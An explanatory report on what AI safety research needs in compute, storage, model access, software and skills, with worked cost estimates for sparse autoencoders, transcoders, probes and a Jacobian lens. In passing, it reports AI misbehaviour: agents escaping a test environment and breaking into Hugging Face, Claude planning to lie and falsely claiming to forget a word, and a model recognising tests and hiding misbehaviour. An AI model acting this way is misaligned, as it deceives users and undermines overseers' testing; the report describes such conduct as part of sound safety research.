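# Compute and Tooling Requirements of AI Safety Research and Their Effect on Funding

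## The inputs that AI safety research needs

AI safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm. Much of it examines models by studying their internal computations, proving that they meet written requirements, or testing how they behave. These methods require time on specialised chips, storage for large amounts of data and, often, permission from the company that owns the model. If researchers cannot get something a method requires, they may not develop that method, however good it is, and may use a cheaper or more convenient one instead.

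Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, also need their chips to serve customers and to do research meant to make models more capable. Safety research appears to get a small share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that safety used about 6 percent of research compute, based on rough labels for a single week.

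### Interpretability, formal verification and auditing

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps governed by billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights. As the model processes text, it computes further numbers, called activations, at every step. Interpretability is the study of what these internal computations represent and do. This research needs the weights, a body of text to run through the model, and the activations that the run produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it, going back a step when it fails. The parts are hard to find because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.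 Other researchers start from a concept, such as deception, and look for activations that track it, often with a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations). The result is an explanation of some piece of the model's behaviour, or a detector for it. The paper's practical standard for an explanation is that it should let someone predict what the model will do, or control or improve it.

Formal verification comes from hardware and software engineering, where it is used to prove that a circuit or program can never do certain things. It requires a mathematical description of the system, which for a neural network means the weights and the order of the operations, and a specification, which states precisely the property to prove and the inputs for which it should hold. For an image classifier, the specification might be that no change of up to 1 percent in the brightness of any pixels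 alters the label of a particular photograph. That covers far more images than anyone could test individually. The verification program either proves the property for all of them, finds a counterexample, or gives no answer because it ran out of time or used approximations that were too coarse. A proof guarantees only what the specification covers, so someone has to write a specification that is worth proving.

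An audit examines a model or its developer against stated questions or standards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term for evaluations of both the model and the methods behind it. Auditors need some way of querying the model, a set of test tasks and whatever information the developer will share. If the model can run code or browse the web, they also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which it can act without reaching real systems. They report findings, for example that a model can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, or that a developer's claim about its safeguards holds up. An audit tests only a sample of the model's behaviour, so it can miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that better access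 makes such misses rarer, and treats time as a separate input. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Counting compute

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Converting between FLOP and chip-hours requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it reaches in real work. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

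Models use compute for training and inference. In training, a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, with the weights fixed. An audit consists largely of inference. Interpretability researchers also start with inference, to collect activations, and often then train small networks on them.

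A rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives the cost of both. To process one token, a model multiplies a number by each of its weights and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so four more operations per weight. Hence:

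training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The rule needs one adjustment for many of the largest models, which are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

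NVIDIA lists a peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for its current Rubin chip when working with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would need about 385,000 chip-hours, or a thousand Rubin chips for 16 days. Later stages of training, failed runs and experiments would require more. In an undated summary, Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some fifty times as much as this run.

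The rule is less accurate for long texts because it omits most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted computation equals the rest of the forward pass when the text has twelve times as many tokens as the model has activations per token in one layer. A model with 7,000 such activations reaches this point at 84,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, and its designers compressed the attention mechanism to limit the computation. For texts of ordinary length, the rule is accurate enough for its main use, distinguishing cheap projects from impossible ones.

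Laboratories own or rent several kinds of chip, so comparing their total compute requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI explains that the H100 is the standard because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and cautions that paper specifications are an imperfect guide to real performance. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which matter a good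 deal for studying large models.

### Chip memory and storage

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in the memory of the chips that process them. The space they need is the number of parameters times the number of bytes per parameter. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes, so a model of a trillion parameters takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000 gigabytes.

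A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights alone would fill seven chips. Developers can store weights less precisely to save space, but the model still needs four chips at 8 bits and two at 4 bits, which is about the lowest precision in common use.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, have passed this size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes one with 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which take up 1,400 gigabytes and need at least five Rubin chips. Its mixture-of-experts design activates only 104 billion parameters for any one token. This reduces the computation but not the memory required, since the next token may need different experts, so a researcher with one or two chips still cannot load the whole model.

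Five chips is also a minimum. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* points out that the same memory has to hold the model's record of the text so far, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Work that needs gradients (measures of how changing each weight or activation would change the output) takes still more memory, as does fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks of 72 that share 20.7 terabytes of memory. A rack has ample memory for any of this work, but buying one is a purchase on the scale of a data centre.

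Storage is the cheaper, slower disk space where data stays after the chips have finished with it. Auditors use it to keep transcripts, while interpretability researchers keep activations, which fill it much faster. Kimi K3, for example, has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so storing one set of activations per layer means keeping about 667,000 numbers for every token of text.

### Model access

Anyone with money can rent chips and disks. Even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run on rented chips, according to Epoch AI. But only the developer of a closed model can give access to its weights.

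Casper and colleagues sort access to a model into levels. With black-box access, a researcher can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as when a developer also reveals the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next token. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. These definitions are not settled. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can verify for governments, places activations and gradients under grey-box access and reserves "white-box" for full weights, training data and the training process. A report that an auditor had grey-box access is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives its definition.

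The level of access determines which techniques researchers can use. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, black-box access is enough for running test sets and manually trying to provoke bad behaviour, but mechanistic interpretability, fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks require white-box access or a close substitute. As a substitute, they propose letting researchers run any analysis they like on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights. Formal verification of a network also requires its weights.

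Outside researchers may get only limited access even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the response after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

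Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can make up for poor access with other inputs. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks, varying the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe. More queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access did when the task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive when the task was to detect that a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. So some inputs can stand in for others, depending on the task. The experiment doesn't show whether chips can make up for poor access, because they use "compute" to mean the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, which was at most 200,000. Two of the three tasks also used small classifiers that they had trained themselves.

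### Software and skilled labour

A researcher who has a model's weights and enough chips still needs software to study the model. Standard programs for running models are designed for fast output and discard activations as they go, so interpretability research depends on tools that capture activations, change them and resume the computation. Formal verification uses solvers, which search for proofs or counterexamples, and proof assistants, which check each step of a proof that a person or another program has written. Auditors need test tasks, code that runs a model through them thousands of times, and sandboxes that the model can't escape.

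The supply of skilled people is harder to scale than these other inputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the work as difficult and laborious, requiring careful analysis by a human specialist. In formal verification, someone has to express a vague goal, such as "the model should not deceive its users", in mathematics, and nobody knows how to do this for most such goals. An audit takes up the time of both the auditor and the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to set up the safeguards for outside access, and that a company may have few people who know how.

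The table sets the three methods against these inputs and marks the one that each needs most.

| Input | Interpretability | Formal verification | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Running the model; training small networks on its activations | Solver runs, on AI chips or ordinary processors | Inference over many test runs |
| Chip memory | The whole model, plus gradients for some techniques | The network under proof, usually a small one | Often the developer's, when the auditor queries the model remotely |
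| Storage | Activations, in very large amounts | Little | Transcripts and logs |
| Model access | **Needs most:** weights and activations | Weights, when the proof concerns a network | **Needs most:** the developer's permission, from queries up to full white-box access |
| Software | Tools that capture and change activations | Solvers and proof assistants | Test tasks and sandboxes |
| Skilled labour | Specialists who interpret and test the parts | **Needs most:** people who can write specifications and proofs | Test designers, and the developer's staff |

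## The compute and storage cost of interpretability

The compute and storage an interpretability project needs depend mainly on whether the researcher knows in advance what to look for. A thousand short example texts and a few minutes on rented chips can be enough to check whether a model represents one chosen concept, such as deception. Listing the concepts a model uses, without choosing them beforehand, takes far more compute and storage. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large number, so that people can read them.

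### How researchers train an SAE

SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how language models store concepts. The first is that a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the activations at one point in the network. The second is that a model can represent many more directions than it has neurons, because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They considered the two hypotheses useful in practice but not well tested.

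Researchers first run inference on several billion tokens of ordinary text and save the model's activations at one or more chosen points in the network, called sites. A common site is the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Its width, the number of activations it holds for each token, is 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with about 9 billion parameters and 42 layers.

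Next they train the SAE on the saved activations. Call the activations for one token x. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values, f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

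L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, the SAE could spread every x over thousands of features that mean nothing to a reader. Templeton and colleagues add up the feature values after scaling each by the length of its direction, so that shrinking the values and stretching the directions doesn't lower the penalty. This kind of penalty is known to make active features look weaker than they are. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the features that are not zero. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million.

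Researchers have no agreed measure of how good a set of features is, so they don't know the right value of λ, the sparsity coefficient. They therefore train several versions of the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) with different values of λ, and pay for each training run.

The features come without names, so the last step is to label them. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) then check the answer by asking the labelling model to use its own description to pick out the texts that activate the feature from a shuffled set. Labelling and checking both require inference, which adds up over many features. Suppose each feature takes 2,000 tokens to label and the labelling model has 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Labelling 30 million features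 would then take 2 × 49 billion × 2,000 × 30 million, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is more than a hundred times the compute needed to train one typical SAE.

Once the features are labeled, researchers can look up which ones are active while the model answers a question, or change a feature's value and observe the effect. When Templeton and colleagues increased the value of a feature for secrecy, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user.

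### The cost of one SAE

The space that the activations need is

storage = tokens × width × bytes per number × sites.

The formula gives about 57 terabytes per site for 8 billion tokens of text, using Gemma 2 9B's width of 3,584 and 2 bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 bytes per number, which doubles this to 115 terabytes, close to the roughly 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) they report. They recorded three sites in each of the model's 42 layers. Across this model and the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the data for 8 billion tokens came to about 17 pebibytes (19 petabytes).

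The training cost follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. An SAE has one weight for each pair of activation and feature in the encoder, and as many again in the decoder, so

training compute ≈ 6 × tokens × 2 × width × features.

An SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights. Training it on 8 billion tokens of the model's activations takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE of this size in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3s, an old generation of Google's AI chips. At that speed, the whole run takes about a day.

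Collecting the activations takes more compute than training on them. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three times as much as training the SAE. But a single run produces the activations for every site, so researchers store them and can then train any number of SAEs on the same data. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They would still generate activations on the fly if disk space were short, or if they knew the exact training settings beforehand and would not need the activations again.

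The disks also have to be fast, because an SAE is a shallow network and the chips finish each batch quickly. A batch of 4,096 tokens holds 59 megabytes of activations, so at one batch every 45 milliseconds the disks must deliver 1.3 gigabytes per second to a single training run. To avoid multiplying that rate by the number of runs, Lieberum and colleagues built servers that read the data once and passed it to several runs at the same time.

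### Gemma Scope

None of these costs is large for a company that trains language models, but they become large when researchers want to cover a whole model, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope in July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every site in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Counting the versions with different values of λ, they released more than 2,000.

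The figures in the table come from putting their numbers of sites, features and tokens into the training formula, for one version of each SAE. The calculation treats all sites in a model as equally wide, which is nearly true.

| SAEs | Number | FLOP for each | FLOP for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 features, every site | 126 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 1 million features, three layers | 3 | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
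| Gemma 2 2B, about 1 million features, three layers | 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 features, every site | 78 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| All others | about 220 | up to 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Total | about 430 | | 1.2 × 10²² |

About half of the compute went to the 126 medium-sized SAEs on the 9B model because there were so many. Another 30 percent went to the six largest, which had more features and trained on twice as much text. Even the SAE that used the most compute needed only about one six-hundredth of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. With nearly five versions of each SAE, the total rises to at least 5.4 × 10²² FLOP.

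Google published two figures for the real total, and they agree closely. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, puts it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20 percent of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B is almost twenty times smaller but was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15 percent of that is 6.5 × 10²². The estimate from the table is a little lower, as expected, because it counts only the SAEs that Google released.

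Gemma 2 9B was trained partly on labels generated by another model. Google DeepMind did not count the compute for generating those labels when it calculated the 15 percent figure. Including it would make the SAEs' share smaller.

Chips have since become so much faster that compute would no longer be the hard part. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the previous section, 6.3 × 10²² FLOP would take about 2,500 hours on a Rubin chip, or a day and a half on one 72-chip rack. The real time would be much longer, because that speed is for 8-bit numbers and Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit ones. But the activations, of which Google saved about 20 pebibytes in all, would take up as much space as they did in 2024.

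Researchers who use the released SAEs need very little of the compute and storage that went into producing them. One medium-sized SAE takes up about 4 gigabytes, and people can try the SAEs on the website Neuronpedia without downloading anything. Lieberum and colleagues released the weights because the cost of training a full set was holding back researchers outside industry. However, outsiders who rely on these SAEs are limited to the models, the sites within them, and the text that Google picked.

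### Gemma Scope 2 and transcoders

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a larger set for its five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set covers every layer of each model and includes versions adapted to the chat-tuned models as well as the originals. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as before, and training over 1 trillion parameters.

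Many of the new networks are transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the activations at a site, while a transcoder takes the input of a layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately) and predicts its output, also using a few active features. An SAE can show that a feature for "Texas" was active and then a feature for "Austin". With transcoders, researchers can calculate how much the first contributed to the second, because the link between them becomes linear once the model's attention is held fixed. They can follow such links through the network to draw a circuit, the chain of steps that led to an answer. A transcoder for a single layer takes about as much compute to train as an SAE with the same number of features.

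Cross-layer transcoders need much more compute and storage than separate transcoders for each layer. Each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, because models often spread a single concept over several layers, and separate transcoders would learn it repeatedly. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all the MLPs of an 18-layer model. The first layer's features need 18 decoders, the second layer's need 17, and so on, for a total of 18 × 19 / 2 = 171, while separate transcoders need 18. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it would need 1,953 decoders instead of 62. Both the parameters and the compute therefore grow with the square of the number of layers.

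McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute with sparse kernels, chip programs that skip multiplications by zero. Because nearly all features are zero on any given token, the compute then grows roughly linearly with the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to spread them over many chips. The team also saved training time by starting each multi-layer network from already trained single-layer ones, leaving out features that duplicated an earlier layer's.

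McDougall and colleagues still describe multi-layer networks as much more costly to train. They made cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and gave the three larger models a network that covers four selected layers. The likely reason is cost. The most complete tool in the set is therefore available only for the models least able to do anything dangerous.

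It is also unclear how far cross-layer transcoders, which need more compute and storage, can be trusted. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model known to reach its answer in several steps. The transcoder reproduced the answer but replaced the steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also presents early evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour.

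Other researchers have tried to reduce the compute needed to find circuits. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, places SAEs at intervals along the residual stream rather than at every layer. This saves compute in proportion to the number of layers skipped, but leaves the computation between SAEs unexplained.

### Whether finding every feature would cost more than training the model

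These projects find only some of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all of them, in every layer, would probably take much more compute than training the model did. They called this untenable and said that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

Templeton and colleagues gave no calculation and didn't know how many features there were. They had trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and thought they were probably still short by orders of magnitude. One reason is that rare concepts only get their own feature in a large SAE, and another is that large SAEs waste much of their capacity. In the smallest SAE, 2 percent of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active over 10 million tokens, compared with 65 percent in the largest. The largest therefore had 32 times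 as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. They expected better training methods to reduce this waste.

The formulas can be used to check whether their conclusion is plausible for a current model such as Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and a width of 7,168. An SAE with 34 million features for one layer would have 480 billion weights, over four times as many as Kimi K3 uses to process a token. If 8 billion tokens were enough, training it would take 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and training a set for all 93 layers would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The activations from all the layers would fill 21 petabytes at 4 bytes per number. For comparison, training a model with 104 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, the amount that DeepSeek used, takes about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

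So learning 34 million features per layer would take about a tenth as much compute as training the model, and learning ten times as many would take about the same amount as training it. If Templeton and colleagues were right that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set, learning all the features would take more compute than training the model did. This estimate is, if anything, too low, because rarer features need more text. In their experiments, larger compute budgets were best spent on increasing both the number of features and the amount of training text, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. Each increase in compute improved the loss by less than the one before.

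The conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. First, training SAEs could come to require less compute. Sparse kernels are a step in that direction, and Templeton and colleagues suggested building SAEs as mixtures of experts or finding ways to learn rare features from less text. Second, there might be fewer features than they feared, or, as they also suggested, "all the features" might not be a meaningful quantity.

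In later work, McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs miss some features entirely, and list as an open problem how much they miss and how much that matters in practice. Part of the field has stopped aiming for completeness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, distinguishes an "ambitious" approach, which seeks a complete account of how a model works, from a "pragmatic" one, which is organised around specific safety tasks. Pragmatic researchers care much less about the resources needed to find every feature than about whether a method that needs fewer does the task equally well.

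### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe takes less compute than an SAE. It multiplies each activation at one site in the model by a weight and sums the results to give a score for a single concept. For Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,584 weights and a constant. Almost all the compute goes to running the model on the examples, which takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a thousand examples of 100 tokens each. Training the SAE with 131,072 features, including collecting its activations, takes as much compute as about 100,000 such probes.

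Steering vectors take about as little compute. A researcher averages a model's activations on texts that involve a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the difference to the activations as the model generates text. This pushes the output towards the concept, or away from it if the researcher subtracts the difference instead.

On compute alone, an SAE is worth training only if a researcher wants to look for an enormous number of concepts. But SAEs can also save labour and reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Each probe needs its own labelled examples, which somebody has to write or collect. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE only has to be trained once, after which a researcher can usually find the relevant feature with one or a few prompts. While studying a case in which Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, they also came across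 a feature for internal conflict. When they amplified it, Claude answered correctly that it couldn't forget the word.

In a few cases, they also compared the two methods by building probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They could not make sense of the texts that activated the probes, and in most cases adding the probe's direction failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. However, probes are weakest when built from so few examples, and they cautioned against generalising the result to all probes.

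With enough labelled data, ordinary linear probes can outperform probes built on SAE features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported this result in March 2025 for recognising harmful intent in users' messages, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. The researchers had chosen the concept beforehand, so the result doesn't weaken the case for using SAEs to find concepts nobody thought to look for. But many safety tasks also target a known concept, such as catching users who ask for help with weapons. To be worth using for these tasks, SAEs have to outperform linear probes, which need almost no compute.

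The team nevertheless went on to train Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues write that over the year they became less interested in new SAE designs and more interested in using SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour in real models. They still list as an open question how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks.

### A cheap method on a frontier model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labelled examples but uses far fewer computing resources than an SAE. The paper applies it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens translates the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

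The researchers build one square table of numbers for each layer. They measure how a small change in each activation at that layer would change the activations at the end of the network, for the current token and later ones, and average the results over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage and keeps the model's general tendency to put a given activation pattern into words. To read the model's activations, the researchers multiply them by the table and then by the model's output weights, which turn activations into scores for words.

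The main expense is the backward passes, since each passage needs one for every number in the width of the residual stream. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Kimi K3 can serve as a stand-in. Passing a change back through the network without updating the weights takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

2 × 104 billion × 128,000 tokens × 7,168 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

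At the same 8-bit speed as before, that is about eight chip-hours on Rubin chips to cover all the layers. A single SAE with 34 million features, for one layer of the same model, would need about 120 times as much compute. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens did better than two older methods of the same type with as few as ten passages, and that more passages brought modest gains.

The researchers used the lens to look for concepts that the model represented but did not express. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens but not in the model's output. So did "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had otherwise concealed. Because each reading takes only one multiplication per layer, they suggest running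 the lens over large numbers of transcripts to flag those that people should review.

The lens takes little compute, but it can describe at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In roughly the first third of the network, its readings are mostly noise. It can only name concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions to fix this, and both take more compute. One covers about 12,700 common words and needs a few hundred forward passes for each, several million in total. The other can produce whole phrases, such as "expose his affair and", but requires fine-tuning two additional models. They do not think that watching the lens would catch every dangerous plan, since a behaviour that training has made automatic might never pass through the part of the model that the lens reads. They also used SAEs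 and transcoders in several of their experiments, so the lens has not replaced these more compute-intensive methods even at Anthropic.

Building the lens also requires gradients. Anyone with enough chips can use Anthropic's released code to build one for an open-weight model, but outsiders can't build one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

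## Software and model access for studying a model's internals

The standard software for serving models to users discards activations as it runs, so interpretability researchers have written their own tools, which work on models whose weights they can load. The same tools could work on closed models, but only with the developer's cooperation.

### Why serving software hides activations

AI chips often spend more time moving numbers to and from memory than doing arithmetic on them. Serving software reduces this movement by fusing operations, which means merging several steps into one without writing the intermediate results to memory. Researchers then can't read those results, which include the attention pattern, a table of how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Fused attention computes the table in small blocks and discards each block after use, so a researcher who wants the table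 has to switch to a slower version that keeps it. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, forces this switch for at least one family of models, according to its documentation. Other models compute the queries, keys and values (three sets of activations used in attention) in a single multiplication, and *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, another page of the documentation, describes the extra component needed to separate them.

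Low-precision weights add another difficulty. With 4-bit weights, the software stores each weight as one of 16 levels, along with a scale shared by a block of weights, and computes the actual weight only when it multiplies. Tools built for ordinary numbers can't use weights in this form. Some software also rounds the activations, and rounding has no useful gradient because a tiny change in a number usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. A researcher can avoid these problems with a higher-precision copy of the model, but a 16-bit copy of Kimi K3 would take up 5,600 gigabytes and need at least twenty Rubin chips instead of five.

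Large models also have to run on several chips, often with a slice of every layer on each. If eight chips share a layer of 14,336 neurons, each holds 1,792 of them, and a researcher who wants to change neuron 8,929 needs a program that can find it on the fifth chip. Each chip computes only a partial sum of the layer's output, so the complete activations aren't available until the chips add their sums together.

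Standard serving programs, such as vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, give users only black-box access, even when the model's weights are public (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*).

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a common experiment that needs more than black-box access. It tests whether a particular activation causes a particular output, by copying the activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, and the right answer is "John". The experiment then has three steps:

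1. Run the first prompt and save the activations at one site, for example the residual stream after layer 10 at the name of the person giving the drink.
2. Run the second prompt as far as the same site, overwrite its activations with the saved ones, and let the model finish.
3. Compare the model's scores for the two names.

If d is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the usual measure is

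effect = (d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second).

An effect near 1 means the copied activations were enough to turn the second answer into the first, and an effect near 0 means they made no difference. Repeating the experiment for every layer and token shows where the model carries the information about who gave the drink. A probe can't establish this, because it may detect information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

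The software therefore has to name each site, copy the activations there, and write them into another run before its later layers start. It also has to leave the rest of the computation unchanged, or the researcher will be studying a slightly different model. The program must access layers in order because it can't go back to one that the model has already passed. In NNsight, one of the main tools, requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 in the same run causes an error, according to its manual, NDIF's *nnsight*.

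Patching takes very little compute. For a prompt of 15 tokens, a map of all 93 layers of Kimi K3 requires 1,395 runs, or

2 × 104 billion × 15 × 1,395 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

One Rubin chip could do that much arithmetic in under a second at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. The real time would be longer because short prompts use chips inefficiently, but the amount of arithmetic would still not be the obstacle. The researcher's difficulty is getting access to the five or more chips needed to run the model, and to software that can patch a model spread across them.

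### Tools for open-weight models

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he was frustrated with the open-source tools for studying a model's internals. Garcon, a tool Anthropic built for its own staff, inspired the library's main features, according to the TransformerLens introduction.

Through version 2, TransformerLens developers rewrote every supported model to fit a common design, with a named access point, called a hook, at each step. Code written for one model then worked on the others. But each new architecture (the type and arrangement of a model's parts) needed another rewrite, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. The library supported about 200 models and fell behind what people wanted to study. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead uses the version of each model published on Hugging Face and attaches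 the hooks through an adapter (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Models with the same architecture can share an adapter, so support for 48 architectures covers about 9,000 models, although the developers haven't verified all of them.

Version 3.0 came out with no option for spreading a model over several chips, which the old version had, and no tested way of loading low-precision weights. A model like Kimi K3 needs both, and Larson planned to add them within three months. Older experiments may also give different numbers in the new version, because the library no longer converts a model's weights to an equivalent but tidier form on loading unless the user requests it.

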